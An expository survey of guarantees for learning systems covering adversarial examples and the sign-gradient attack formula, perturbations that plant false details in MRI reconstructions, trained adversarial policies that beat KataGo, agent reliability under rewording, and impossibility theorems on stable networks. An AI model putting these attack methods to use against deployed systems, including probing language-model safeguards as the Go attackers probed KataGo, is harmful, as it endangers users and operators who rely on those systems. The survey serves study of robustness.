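# Stability and correctness guarantees for learning systems, and the cost of certifying AI without them

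## What it means to guarantee the behaviour of a learning system

A learning system is a computer system in which at least one part was fitted to data instead of being written as rules by a programmer. Examples include image classifiers, the perception software of driverless cars and the language models behind chatbots. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. A guarantee, in the mathematical sense, is a statement, proved under listed assumptions, that the system meets its specification, either always or with a stated probability.

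Some conventional software comes with guarantees, and these can be valuable. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann describes an earlier American project that put software with correctness proofs, including a small operating-system core called seL4, on a manned helicopter and other real machines. The proved components withstood lengthy testing by people acting as attackers.

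Large neural networks have no comparable guarantees. Several research agencies and mathematicians link this lack to two known problems. Learning systems are brittle, meaning they fail under changes that a competent person would consider small or irrelevant. They are also expensive to certify, where certification means that an authority or assessor accepts the evidence that a system is fit for a stated use. On this view, the field lacks mathematics that connects learning to proofs of stability, stated uncertainty and correctness. Whether that is right depends on what those terms mean, and "stability" alone has three meanings.

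### From data to a function

Take a small drone that has to hover above a marked landing pad and finds its position with a downward-facing camera. Engineers fly it by hand and collect $n$ images $x_i$, each paired with the drone's true displacement from the pad, $y_i$. They choose a function $f_\theta$ with a large number of adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ that scores how far an estimate lies from the truth. Training means searching for parameters that make the average loss small:

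$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The usual search method is gradient descent. A program calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the average loss, moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. No one writes down what a landing pad looks like. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) observes that the training data are what specifies such a component. This is an unusual specification because it lists examples without defining the correct behaviour for inputs between them.

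The function $f_\theta$ is often a ReLU network. It treats the image as a long list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of offsets, and replaces every negative number with zero:

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_{k+1} = \max(0,\; W_k h_k + b_k)$$

"ReLU" stands for rectified linear unit, the part that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer skips this step and outputs the estimate. Each unit is either on (it passes its number along) or off (it outputs zero), and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, $f(x) = Ax + c$. The function a ReLU network computes is therefore made of flat pieces that meet at their edges. A network with only 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, roughly $10^{90}$, and although most of them may never occur, nobody can check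 them one at a time.

So engineers test instead. Suppose the drone's estimate is off by more than 10 centimetres on 1 percent of 10,000 images held out of training. If those images are independent draws from the same source as the ones the drone will meet in flight, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate below about 2.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. This bound applies only to the average. It would be the same whether the errors fell at random or nearly all fell on images where low sun throws the drone's own shadow across the pad. In the second case, the drone can fly well for weeks and then get many frames in a row wrong in a single afternoon. The average also doesn't constrain the answer on any particular image, since one image barely affects it.

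In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the committee, says that machine-learning researchers may be content with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while safety-critical systems need error rates around $10^{-9}$. For a camera that takes 30 frames a second, 97 percent accuracy would mean nearly one bad estimate every second, compared with one in more than a year of continuous flight at an error rate of $10^{-9}$ per frame.

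### The parts of a guarantee

A full guarantee for the drone might be that this airframe, with this camera, network and controller, stays within half a metre of the pad's centre in every flight where the wind stays below 5 metres a second and the pad is in view and in daylight, backed by a proof that a program can check. This guarantee has five parts: a system, a specification, assumptions, a strength ("in every flight"), and evidence. Any claimed proof of safety is worth checking for all five, because a result about the network alone, for example, covers neither the controller nor the drone.

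In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) divide the problem slightly differently, into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, and it contains most of the assumptions. They require it to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can. Their definition of a guarantee admits a proof for all inputs, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing effort grows. The last is weaker than it sounds, because an estimate that converges in the limit may still be wrong when the system is deployed.

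Strength comes in two main kinds. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a stated set $X$. A probabilistic guarantee holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs drawn from a distribution $D$. Writing $\varphi(x)$ for "the system behaves as specified on $x$":

$$\forall x \in X:\ \varphi(x) \qquad\text{as against}\qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\varphi(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

For the same inputs, a worst-case guarantee is stronger than a probabilistic one, but in practice the two cover different sets of inputs. A typical worst-case result covers all images within a tiny numerical distance of one photograph, while a probabilistic result may cover a whole season of flying. *Science of Safe AI (2025)*, the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, says that worst-case proofs are hard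 to scale and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees suit complex systems better, but they can miss rare events and depend on an assumed distribution of inputs. Participants also worried that planning for exaggerated worst cases makes systems so cautious that they become less safe. For example, a drone that makes an emergency landing whenever it is unsure about a camera frame will eventually land on someone.

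The dependence on $D$ is where most probabilistic guarantees come to grief. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system meets in use and the data that its makers used for training or calibration. A short calculation in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) isolates the damage. Let $r(x)$ be the risk in scenario $x$, $p$ the true distribution of scenarios and $\hat p$ the engineers' estimate of it. Then

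$$\int r\,p \;\le\; \int r\,\hat p \;+\; \Big|\int r\,(p-\hat p)\Big|$$

Engineers can measure the first term on the right by testing or simulation. The second depends on $p$, which they do not know.

A hypothetical example shows how far a drone's failure rate in use can exceed its measured rate. Suppose the drone fails on 80 percent of images with a shadow across the landing pad and on 0.2 percent of the others. If 1 percent of the test images have shadows, the measured failure rate is about 1 percent. If 40 percent of the images on winter afternoons have shadows, the same network fails on about 32 percent of all images from those afternoons, even though the test was conducted honestly.

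Deploying a learning system can itself cause distribution shift. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that has driven a million miles safely. Once human drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the car's safety record would then no longer reflect the conditions it faces. The National Academies committee treats shift as the normal case and notes that traditional learning theory fails under it because the theory assumes a single, unchanging distribution.

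### Stability, uncertainty and correctness on one drone

**Input stability**, which many authors call robustness, means that a small change of input causes only a small change of output. A speck of dust on the lens should not move the position estimate by a metre. The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor $L$ by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs:

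$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

This is a property of the network alone. It involves no motors, wind or time.

**Closed-loop stability** is a property of the whole system in operation. The camera feeds the network, the network feeds the controller, the controller drives the rotors, and the rotors change what the camera sees. The loop is stable if the drone, after a gust, returns to its hover point or stays near it. The classical proof uses a Lyapunov function $V$, an energy-like function of the drone's state (position, speed, tilt) that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If $V$ falls steadily along every path the drone can take, the drone must approach the target, just as friction brings a marble to rest at the bottom of a bowl. The proof usually holds only for starting states within some region, called the region of attraction, so a drone that starts upside down may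 not recover.

**Algorithmic stability** concerns neither the network's inputs nor the flight. It is a property of the training procedure. Replace one of the $n$ training examples, train again, and compare the two resulting networks: if their losses on any example $z$ differ by at most a small $\beta$, the procedure is stable. In symbols, with $A(S)$ the network trained on data set $S$, and $S'$ the same set with one example replaced,

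$$\big|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S'),z)\big| \le \beta$$

Statisticians care about stability because a procedure whose result hardly changes when a single training example changes cannot have memorised individual examples, so its average error on the training data is close to its average error on new data from the same source.

None of these properties implies the others. A network that returns "zero displacement" whatever the camera sees has $L = 0$, and a training procedure that always produces that network has $\beta = 0$, but the drone drifts away in the first breeze. Conversely, a drone can hover well with a network that behaves wildly on images it never receives. People who write that learning systems lack "stability guarantees" often do not say which sense they mean, though it matters a great deal.

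Provable guarantees about uncertainty are usually guarantees of coverage. The system outputs a set $C(x)$, such as a circle on the ground, instead of a single position, and the set must contain the true position $y$ with probability at least 99 percent. This probability is again typically an average over images, so the guarantee can hold even if the circle misses the drone on most of the shadowed images. The system can also easily meet the guarantee with a circle too large to be useful, since one the size of the airfield always contains the drone.

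Correctness means that the system meets its specification, so a guarantee of correctness is only as good as the specification. A proof that the drone stays within half a metre of the pad does not protect a technician kneeling on the pad. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the purer example of an imaginary tool that proves inequalities and attaches a checkable proof to every answer. The mathematician using it still doesn't get the result they wanted, because the tool proves a weaker statement than the one they meant.

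### The claim, and who makes it

The claim about missing mathematics consists of three separate claims, any of which could be true without the others. The brittleness claim is that learning systems without guarantees fail under small changes. Evidence would be a record of such failures and better behaviour from systems with guarantees. The cost claim is that the lack of guarantees makes certification expensive, which one can check against what certifiers ask for and what developers spend. The mathematics claim is that existing theory does not cover stability, uncertainty and correctness together for any single system of useful size. One worked example would refute it. Someone could accept the first two claims and reject the third because they think the theory exists but developers do not use it.

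ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, has put the most money into the idea and described it in the boldest terms. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) argues that testing will be too unreliable to certify powerful AI systems and that proof is a "critical but underexplored foundation". As a sign of neglect, Dalrymple reports that fewer than 0.4 percent of papers at leading AI conferences mention proof or similar methods. Dalrymple also dismisses benchmarks because their assumptions are sound only for infinitely large test sets. That goes too far, because 10,000 independent test images do support a valid bound, as with the drone's 2.2 percent. But they cannot support a conclusion about a different distribution, or about an opponent who chooses the input.

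The resulting programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI models were improving so fast that ARIA no longer needed to pay for specialised ones to write proofs. By May 2026 Ammann, the programme's director, had moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and checking. Under the new plan, AI agents will do the laborious search for a proof, or for a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, and a small trusted program will check the result. The plan still reflects part of the mathematics claim, because Ammann lists a common language for systems that mix software, physical motion, chance and neural networks as unfinished theory.

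The National Academies committee, with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, reached a more mixed verdict. Its central finding was that a new engineering discipline is needed, drawing on both machine learning and systems engineering. The committee judged verification methods to be "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models, which supports the mathematics claim. But it explicitly asked for new theory in only one of its ten research gaps. In others it asked for better data requirements, benchmark data sets, metrics and ways to evaluate whole systems in use.

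*Science of Safe AI* says most clearly that probabilistic guarantees are difficult to integrate into reasoning about larger systems, particularly those that mix AI with traditional software. The goals of RESI, a nonprofit institute that works on safe-by-design AI, include results on how guarantees compose. The claim that certifying AI without such guarantees is costly has less support among these advocates. The New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* describes the benefits of machine learning as "sharply limited" by the difficulty of using it in safety-critical applications, which is more a claim about lost benefits than about the price of certification.

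In *Understanding and Shaping AI Is Also a Job for Applied Mathematicians*, Lim argues that overconfident predictions and failures under distribution shift "reveal gaps in our mathematical understanding", and that larger models alone will not close those gaps. Lim calls the problems mathematical "as much as" engineering ones, but gives no theorem or experiment to show that mathematics is the limiting factor. Levine also wants new mathematics, but chiefly to make AI systems legible, steerable and cooperative, which are different concerns from stability, uncertainty and correctness.

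Sceptics answer that developers could make a lot of progress with the mathematics they already have. They think developers are short of specifications worth proving, data that match the conditions of use, and careful engineering of the whole system. They add that proving a system meets the wrong requirement does not protect anyone.

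## How learned systems fail under small changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a learning system get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to such examples in 2014 by showing that image classifiers mislabelled pictures after changes too small for a person to see. The same altered picture often fooled several networks with different designs and different training data, so the errors could not be blamed on one badly trained network.

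### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ of an image by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. A positive total means "landing pad" and a negative total means "no landing pad". A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ values. Let the average size of a weight be $m = 0.01$, and let an opponent change each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most $\varepsilon = 0.004$. That is about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. The opponent raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way:

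$$\Delta s \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\, m\, n \;=\; 0.004 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \;\approx\; 6$$

Under the standard logistic function, raising the score from −3 to +3 raises the classifier's confidence that the image shows a landing pad from 5 percent to 95 percent. The score's Lipschitz constant is about 1,500 if we measure a change to the image by the largest change in any single pixel value. The constant is that large only because the image has so many pixels.

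Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its individual effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical change in the score is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.016, nearly 400 times smaller than the change the opponent achieves. An engineer could therefore test this classifier with random noise for years and never find the failure.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put forward this argument and proposed that deep networks fail for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. A deep network has no single list of weights to read off, so they used the gradient of the training loss $J$ with respect to the image:

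$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a way to alter an image by shifting each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the network's error. Finding these directions takes one pass of the calculation that training already uses. On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a visible change that leaves the digits legible, one network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Training the network on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped. Training on altered digits cut the error to 17.9 percent, though only against this one way of altering them.

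Later evidence counts against the linear explanation for deep networks. The explanation implies that an image and its altered version should lie on the same flat piece of the function the network computes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that the function bends more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic is therefore exact for a linear score but only a rough guide for a deep network. Even in a deep network, though, a change in a deliberately chosen direction can do far more damage than a random one.

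### Features that predict well and break easily

The arithmetic doesn't explain why training would pick weights that leave a score so exposed. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offered a reason in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Take a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and call any number computed from the image a feature $f(x)$. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an opponent has made the worst small change $\delta$:

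$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] > 0 \qquad\text{as against}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A fragile feature helps predict the label on ordinary inputs but can stop doing so when the input changes slightly. It might be a faint texture that occurs more often in photographs of cats. Training lowers the average loss, and a fragile feature lowers it as much as an equally predictive robust one, so training does not discourage the model from using it.

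The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used small photographs of ten kinds of object. The researchers altered each photograph imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the labels look wrong, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. A new network trained on these pictures and labels correctly classified about 63 percent of ordinary photographs, where guessing would give 10 percent. Only the alterations connected the pictures with their labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the true class in normal photographs.

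The experiment shows only that some adversarial examples arise this way. If this is the main cause, it gives some support to people who blame specifications, because the developers got the low average error they asked for but never asked for a classifier that ignores patterns invisible to people.

### False details in medical scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures spatial frequencies of the body part inside it. To keep the scan short, it takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Software must then recover the true image $x$ from the data $y = Ax + e$, where $A$ is the measurement process and $e$ is the noise. Classical methods look for an image that fits the measurements and can be built from a few standard patterns. Theorems bound the error of these methods if the true image is that simple. Learned methods train a network on pairs of measurements and good images,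 usually without any such theorem.

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) point out in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* that failures are more surprising in image reconstruction than in classification, because a classifier's answer has to jump somewhere between "cat" and "not cat", whereas stable, accurate reconstruction methods already exist. They tested six networks for MRI and CT. For each network $f$, they searched for a small change $r$ to the image that changed the reconstruction as much as possible, as measured by $\|f(y + Ar) - f(y)\|$, where $y$ is the original measurements and $A$ maps an image to its measurements.

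A network's stability under one kind of change was a poor guide to its stability under others. Changes that no one could see in the original image made a network called Deep MRI produce false structures that a doctor might well accept as anatomy, but the same changes did not harm a classical method. Yet Deep MRI clearly reproduced playing-card symbols and letters that the researchers added to the scans, although its training data contained nothing like them. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses erased such details completely. When the researchers gave five of the networks more measurements than they had trained on, which ought to help, three got worse, one levelled off, and only Deep MRI improved.

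However, Antun and colleagues designed their changes to damage the networks, then tried the same changes on the classical method. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021), Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel repeated the comparison on ten knee scans, designing changes against each method separately. The changes designed against the classical method damaged it significantly but affected a network only mildly. They warn against ranking the methods on this evidence, because a search can always miss the most damaging change. They also note that an earlier study, *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020), found learned methods more robust than a classical one. A later review, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), found no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive than classical ones.

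This fits poorly with the brittleness claim, which predicts that systems with guarantees should hold up better. A theorem may limit the error to some constant times the disturbance, but the doctor can still get a bad image if the constant is large or the patient's anatomy is less simple than the theorem assumes.

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, searched for an invisible change to the measurements that would add a false detail, a short white line, to the middle of the reconstruction and leave the rest alone. The search succeeded on brain and knee scans with two widely used kinds of network, and standard measures of image quality could not reliably distinguish the false reconstructions from sound ones. The experiment doesn't support their conclusion that such false details can easily arise from noise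 alone, because a search over 150 steps finds directions that random noise would almost never hit, as in the pixel arithmetic.

Colbrook's *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* reproduces findings from a 2020 competition run by Facebook and New York University, which give better evidence that false details can appear without an attacker. Radiologists who reviewed the entries found a nonexistent blood vessel in one brain, possibly caused by nearby surgical staples, and a false fold or vessel in another. The competition also tested distribution shift with scans from another manufacturer, GE. The GE machine worked in much the same way as the others, but its files lacked extra frequency data that the Philips and Siemens files contained. That difference alone made many of the models useless until their developers modified them. The models were competition entries, not products in hospital use.

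Darestani and colleagues found that distribution shift hurts classical methods too, because engineers tune these methods' settings on a particular set of scans. When they moved every method from one collection of knee scans to another, all lost a similar amount of accuracy, and the method that did best before typically did best afterward. Networks also recovered small signs of disease better than classical methods did. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a clinical review, advises similar caution with networks and classical methods.

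### Beating superhuman Go programs

Unlike an MRI scanner, a program that plays the board game Go faces an opponent in every game, so one might expect training by self-play to expose and fix its weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning with a search through possible continuations. Its developers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

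In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against early passing and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring.

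Both attackers play Go badly enough that amateurs can beat them. Human experts learned the ring trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs. On its own, the trained attacker did less well against other programs, winning about 6 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2025) then tested three defences. They had reason to expect success, since an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves and a defence need not reduce ordinary playing strength. The first defence, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of its practice games from positions that contained the ring trick. A new attacker beat the retrained program by getting it to give away two stones again and again. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and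 training KataGo against it. Each new version could resist all the earlier attackers but not the next one, according to the team's own account, *Beyond the Board* (2024). For the third, the team built a program around a vision transformer, a different type of network from the one that all the vulnerable programs shared. The original ring trick still worked, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

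| Attack | Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pass | Original | No search | 99.9% |
| Ring capture | With rule against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring capture | Original | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Gift of two stones | Retrained by its developers, end of 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| New attacker | Ninth round of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |

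The first three results come from Wang and colleagues, the fourth from the longer 2024 version of Tseng's paper, and the last from *Beyond the Board*. The gift attack works less well than the ring attack when KataGo searches more deeply. More encouragingly, the project's researchers could quickly and easily train a defence against any single attack that did not change.

Go is evidence against the view that developers mainly lack specifications and data. The rules define exactly what counts as a win, a computer can simulate the game perfectly, and developers can generate as many practice games as their budget allows. KataGo still had a weakness, involving rings of stones, that an amateur could understand. The practice games were arguably the wrong data, because two copies of KataGo rarely built such rings, but new attackers found other gaps after the team added the missing positions.

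### Irrelevant changes and the newest models

Language models now act as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how 15 models respond to changes that should not matter. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and the latest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tested them on 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

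The researchers had each instruction reworded five times without a change of meaning, as when "cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan". They also changed the names and data formats that the tools used. In separate runs, they made tools fail at random with 20 percent probability. Their score for each kind of change is the accuracy with the change divided by the accuracy without it, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording lowered scores more, by amounts that varied substantially between models. The most recent models generally did only modestly better.

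This score can overstate a model's stability because it compares averages. An agent that solves half of the tasks with the original wording and only the other half with the new wording would get a perfect score of 1, even though the rewording reversed every outcome.

Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task five times without changing anything. They score an agent's consistency on a task as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of runs in which it succeeds, so five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for every model, even though they turned off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it. Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

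Some apparent unreliability comes from faulty tests. Earlier researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. On the remaining 26, the agents' stated confidence matched their results noticeably better, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Consistency and robustness to changes did not reliably improve, so faulty tests do not explain those problems.

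METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, provides another measure of the gap between capability and reliability. It estimates the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds with a given probability. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the figure is at least 16 hours at 50 percent success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 percent. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the 50 percent figure is uncertain. METR derives these figures from a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length. Extending the curve to 99 percent success would give tasks of about four minutes, but this is little more than an illustration because it is so far from the middle of the data. The gap between the two figures is also weak evidence of brittleness itself, because longer tasks offer more chances to go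 wrong and people's success rates fall with length as well.

Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness generally improves with model size, and that models that reason at length before answering are generally more reliable than those that don't. But larger models were often less consistent from run to run, perhaps because they have more ways of solving the same task. Because commercial models differ in many ways besides size and reasoning time, these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of either. The National Academies committee also lists consistency among the known shortcomings of machine learning that remain unsolved or raise new challenges as models grow.

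In a rough comparison, more search helped KataGo against the ring attacker, but it still lost most of the games. When KataGo went from 4,096 to 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as much search, the attacker's win rate fell from 96 to 72 percent (against slightly different versions of the program). Rabanser and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks. People who try to get around a language model's safeguards look for weak spots much as the Go attackers did, so a good score on ordinary rewordings does not show how the same model would fare against them.

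## Proofs that stable networks exist but training need not find them

A trained network may be brittle because no network could do the task both accurately and stably, or because a suitable network exists but training did not find it. It is usually easy to show that such a network exists. By the universal approximation theorem, a ReLU network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. So if a task has a stable solution, some network comes close to it, but the theorem does not provide a way to find that network's parameters.

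Anders Hansen, a mathematician at Cambridge, and several co-authors have studied this gap between existence and computation. They connect it with the 18th and last problem on Steve Smale's list for the mathematicians of the 21st century, which *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) gives as "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" Smale also wanted a theory of computation that allows for approximate inputs and rounding errors, and Hansen's group works with such a theory.

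### A good network that no program can compute

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, worked on recovering an image $x$ from measurements $y = Ax + e$, as in MRI. A standard classical method picks the $x$ that minimises

$$\lambda\|x\|_1 + \|Ax-y\|_2$$

Here $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $x$, which favours images with few nonzero entries. The term $\|Ax-y\|_2$ measures how badly the image fits the measurements. They asked whether a program can produce a network that returns the minimising image, for this formula or either of two close variants.

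The program has to work from inexact input because the matrix $A$ may contain numbers, such as cosines, that no computer can store in full. It can request $A$ and the measurements to within $2^{-n}$ for any $n$, but it must stop after finitely many requests. The training set also contains example solutions, but each one solves the rounded problem rather than the true one.

The theorem starts from two whole numbers, $K \ge 3$ and $L \ge 1$. For any such pair there is an infinite class of problems, all well-conditioned (the standard measures of a problem's sensitivity are at most 1), with these properties:

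- For each problem, a network exists that returns an exact minimiser for every sample.
- No program can produce a network accurate to $K$ decimal digits for every problem in the class, and no randomised program can do so with a probability above 1/2.
- Some program achieves $K-1$ digits, but no fixed number of training examples is always enough.
- Some program achieves $K-2$ digits from only $L$ training examples.

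A simple example without noise shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner takes one measurement, $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 = 1$. The method picks the solution with the smallest $|x_1|+|x_2|$. If $a_1$ is slightly larger than $a_2$, that solution is $(1/a_1, 0)$, and if $a_2$ is slightly larger, it is $(0, 1/a_2)$. Now suppose both numbers are so close to 1 that they agree in every digit the program has read. The two possible answers, roughly $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are about 1.4 apart, so whatever the program returns is at least 0.7 away from one of them. Reading more digits doesn't help, because some closer pair of numbers will agree in those digits too. Guessing succeeds half the time. If the measurement is $2\times10^{-K}$ instead of 1, the same ambiguity affects only the $K$th digit.

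A classical program for the same minimisation would fail in the same way, because nothing in this example depends on neural networks. The theorem therefore does not explain why a learned method would be more brittle than a classical one.

How much the barrier matters depends on $K$. Colbrook and his co-authors trained networks on 8,000 examples of a small problem with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. In the class built for $K=1$, a standard learned network had an error of 0.30 and their own network had an error of 0.26, and neither improved noticeably when the input precision rose from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-30}$. In the class built for $K=6$, the errors were about 3 millionths and 1.5 millionths, respectively. A radiologist would not notice an error that small, so the barrier matters in medicine only if it affects the first digit or two. Colbrook and his co-authors add that it is typically impossible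 to check whether a program has failed in this way, so nobody could trust a program that was right half the time.

### Where FIRENETs are stable

False details in scans have a simpler explanation, which involves no theory of computation. Suppose a method $\Psi$ reconstructs two images, $x$ and $x'$, each to within $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\| \;\ge\; \|x-x'\| - 2\varepsilon$$

If two images differ by 1, their measurements differ by 0.001, and a method reconstructs each image to within $\varepsilon = 0.01$, then that 0.001 change in the measurements changes the reconstruction by at least 0.98. The method's Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 980. This trade-off between accuracy and stability applies to every method, learned or classical.

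Training a network to withstand the worst disturbances can avoid the instability, but it makes the network less accurate. If $x$ and $x'$ produce identical measurements, the best network under such training returns the average of the two images, so it is wrong about each by half their difference. In one of the group's tests, a network trained on noisy measurements withstood an attack but almost erased a small line of text the researchers had added to the image.

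The way out is to assume something about the images that rules out one of the pair. Colbrook and his co-authors assume that an image consists mostly of a few large wavelet coefficients at each scale (wavelets are small standard patterns of different sizes). They also require the matrix $A$ to have a robust null space property, which implies that any two such images satisfy

$$\|x-x'\| \le C\,\|A(x-x')\|$$

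for some constant $C$. Two clearly different images of this kind then can't have nearly the same measurements. Under these conditions, their algorithm builds a network called a FIRENET, short for "fast iterative restarted network", whose number of layers grows in proportion to $n$ and whose error is at most a constant times

$$\delta + e^{-n}$$

Here $\delta$ covers both the noise and how far the image departs from the assumed pattern. The conditions are realistic for MRI. With a suitable random choice of frequencies, the matrix has the required property with high probability once the number of measurements exceeds the number of large coefficients times a logarithmic factor.

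The algorithm takes the matrix, the expected number of large coefficients and a few bounds as inputs, but no training images. A FIRENET's layers carry out the steps of a classical optimisation method, so it is closer to a classical algorithm written as a network than to a learning system. The guarantee depends on someone first stating what the images look like, which gives some support to those who think a lack of specifications is the main obstacle.

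### When every accurate network of a given size is unstable

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, proved a related result for classification. In two dimensions, their construction divides a square into vertical stripes that become thinner towards the left edge and are labelled alternately 0 and 1. The training points lie in different stripes, with those labelled 0 on the bottom edge and those labelled 1 a tiny height $\delta$ above it.

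A network can get every label right using only the height. It will also do well on new points from the same source, but lowering all the points by $\delta$ makes it misclassify every 1 as a 0, even though every point stays in its stripe. A stable network would have to use the stripes instead. Along the bottom edge, a ReLU network's output has at most $\prod_i (N_i+1)$ straight pieces, where $N_i$ is the number of units in hidden layer $i$. If there are several times more stripes than pieces, the network can't match the alternating labels.

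Theorem 2.2 of their paper makes this precise for any fixed number of input values $d \ge 2$. It covers an uncountable family of labelling functions $f$. For each $f$ and each $\varepsilon > 0$, there are probability distributions with the following properties. Take any architecture, any probability of failure $p$ and any whole number $q$. Draw $r$ training examples and $s$ validation examples independently, with

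$$r+s \;\ge\; C\max\Big\{p^{-3},\; q^{3/2}\big[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}\Big\}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $L-1$ is now the number of hidden layers. With probability above $1-p$:

- Some network with this architecture minimises the training loss and labels every training and validation example correctly.
- For every network with this architecture, a single shift smaller than $\varepsilon$, in at most two input values, causes errors on at least $q$ of the examples.
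- A network of some other size gives the correct label everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of every example, provided that $\varepsilon \le \big(C\max(r,s)/p\big)^{-4}$.

The result covers every network with the given architecture, so no training method can avoid it, including training on altered examples. The height $\delta$ is a fragile feature, like those Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

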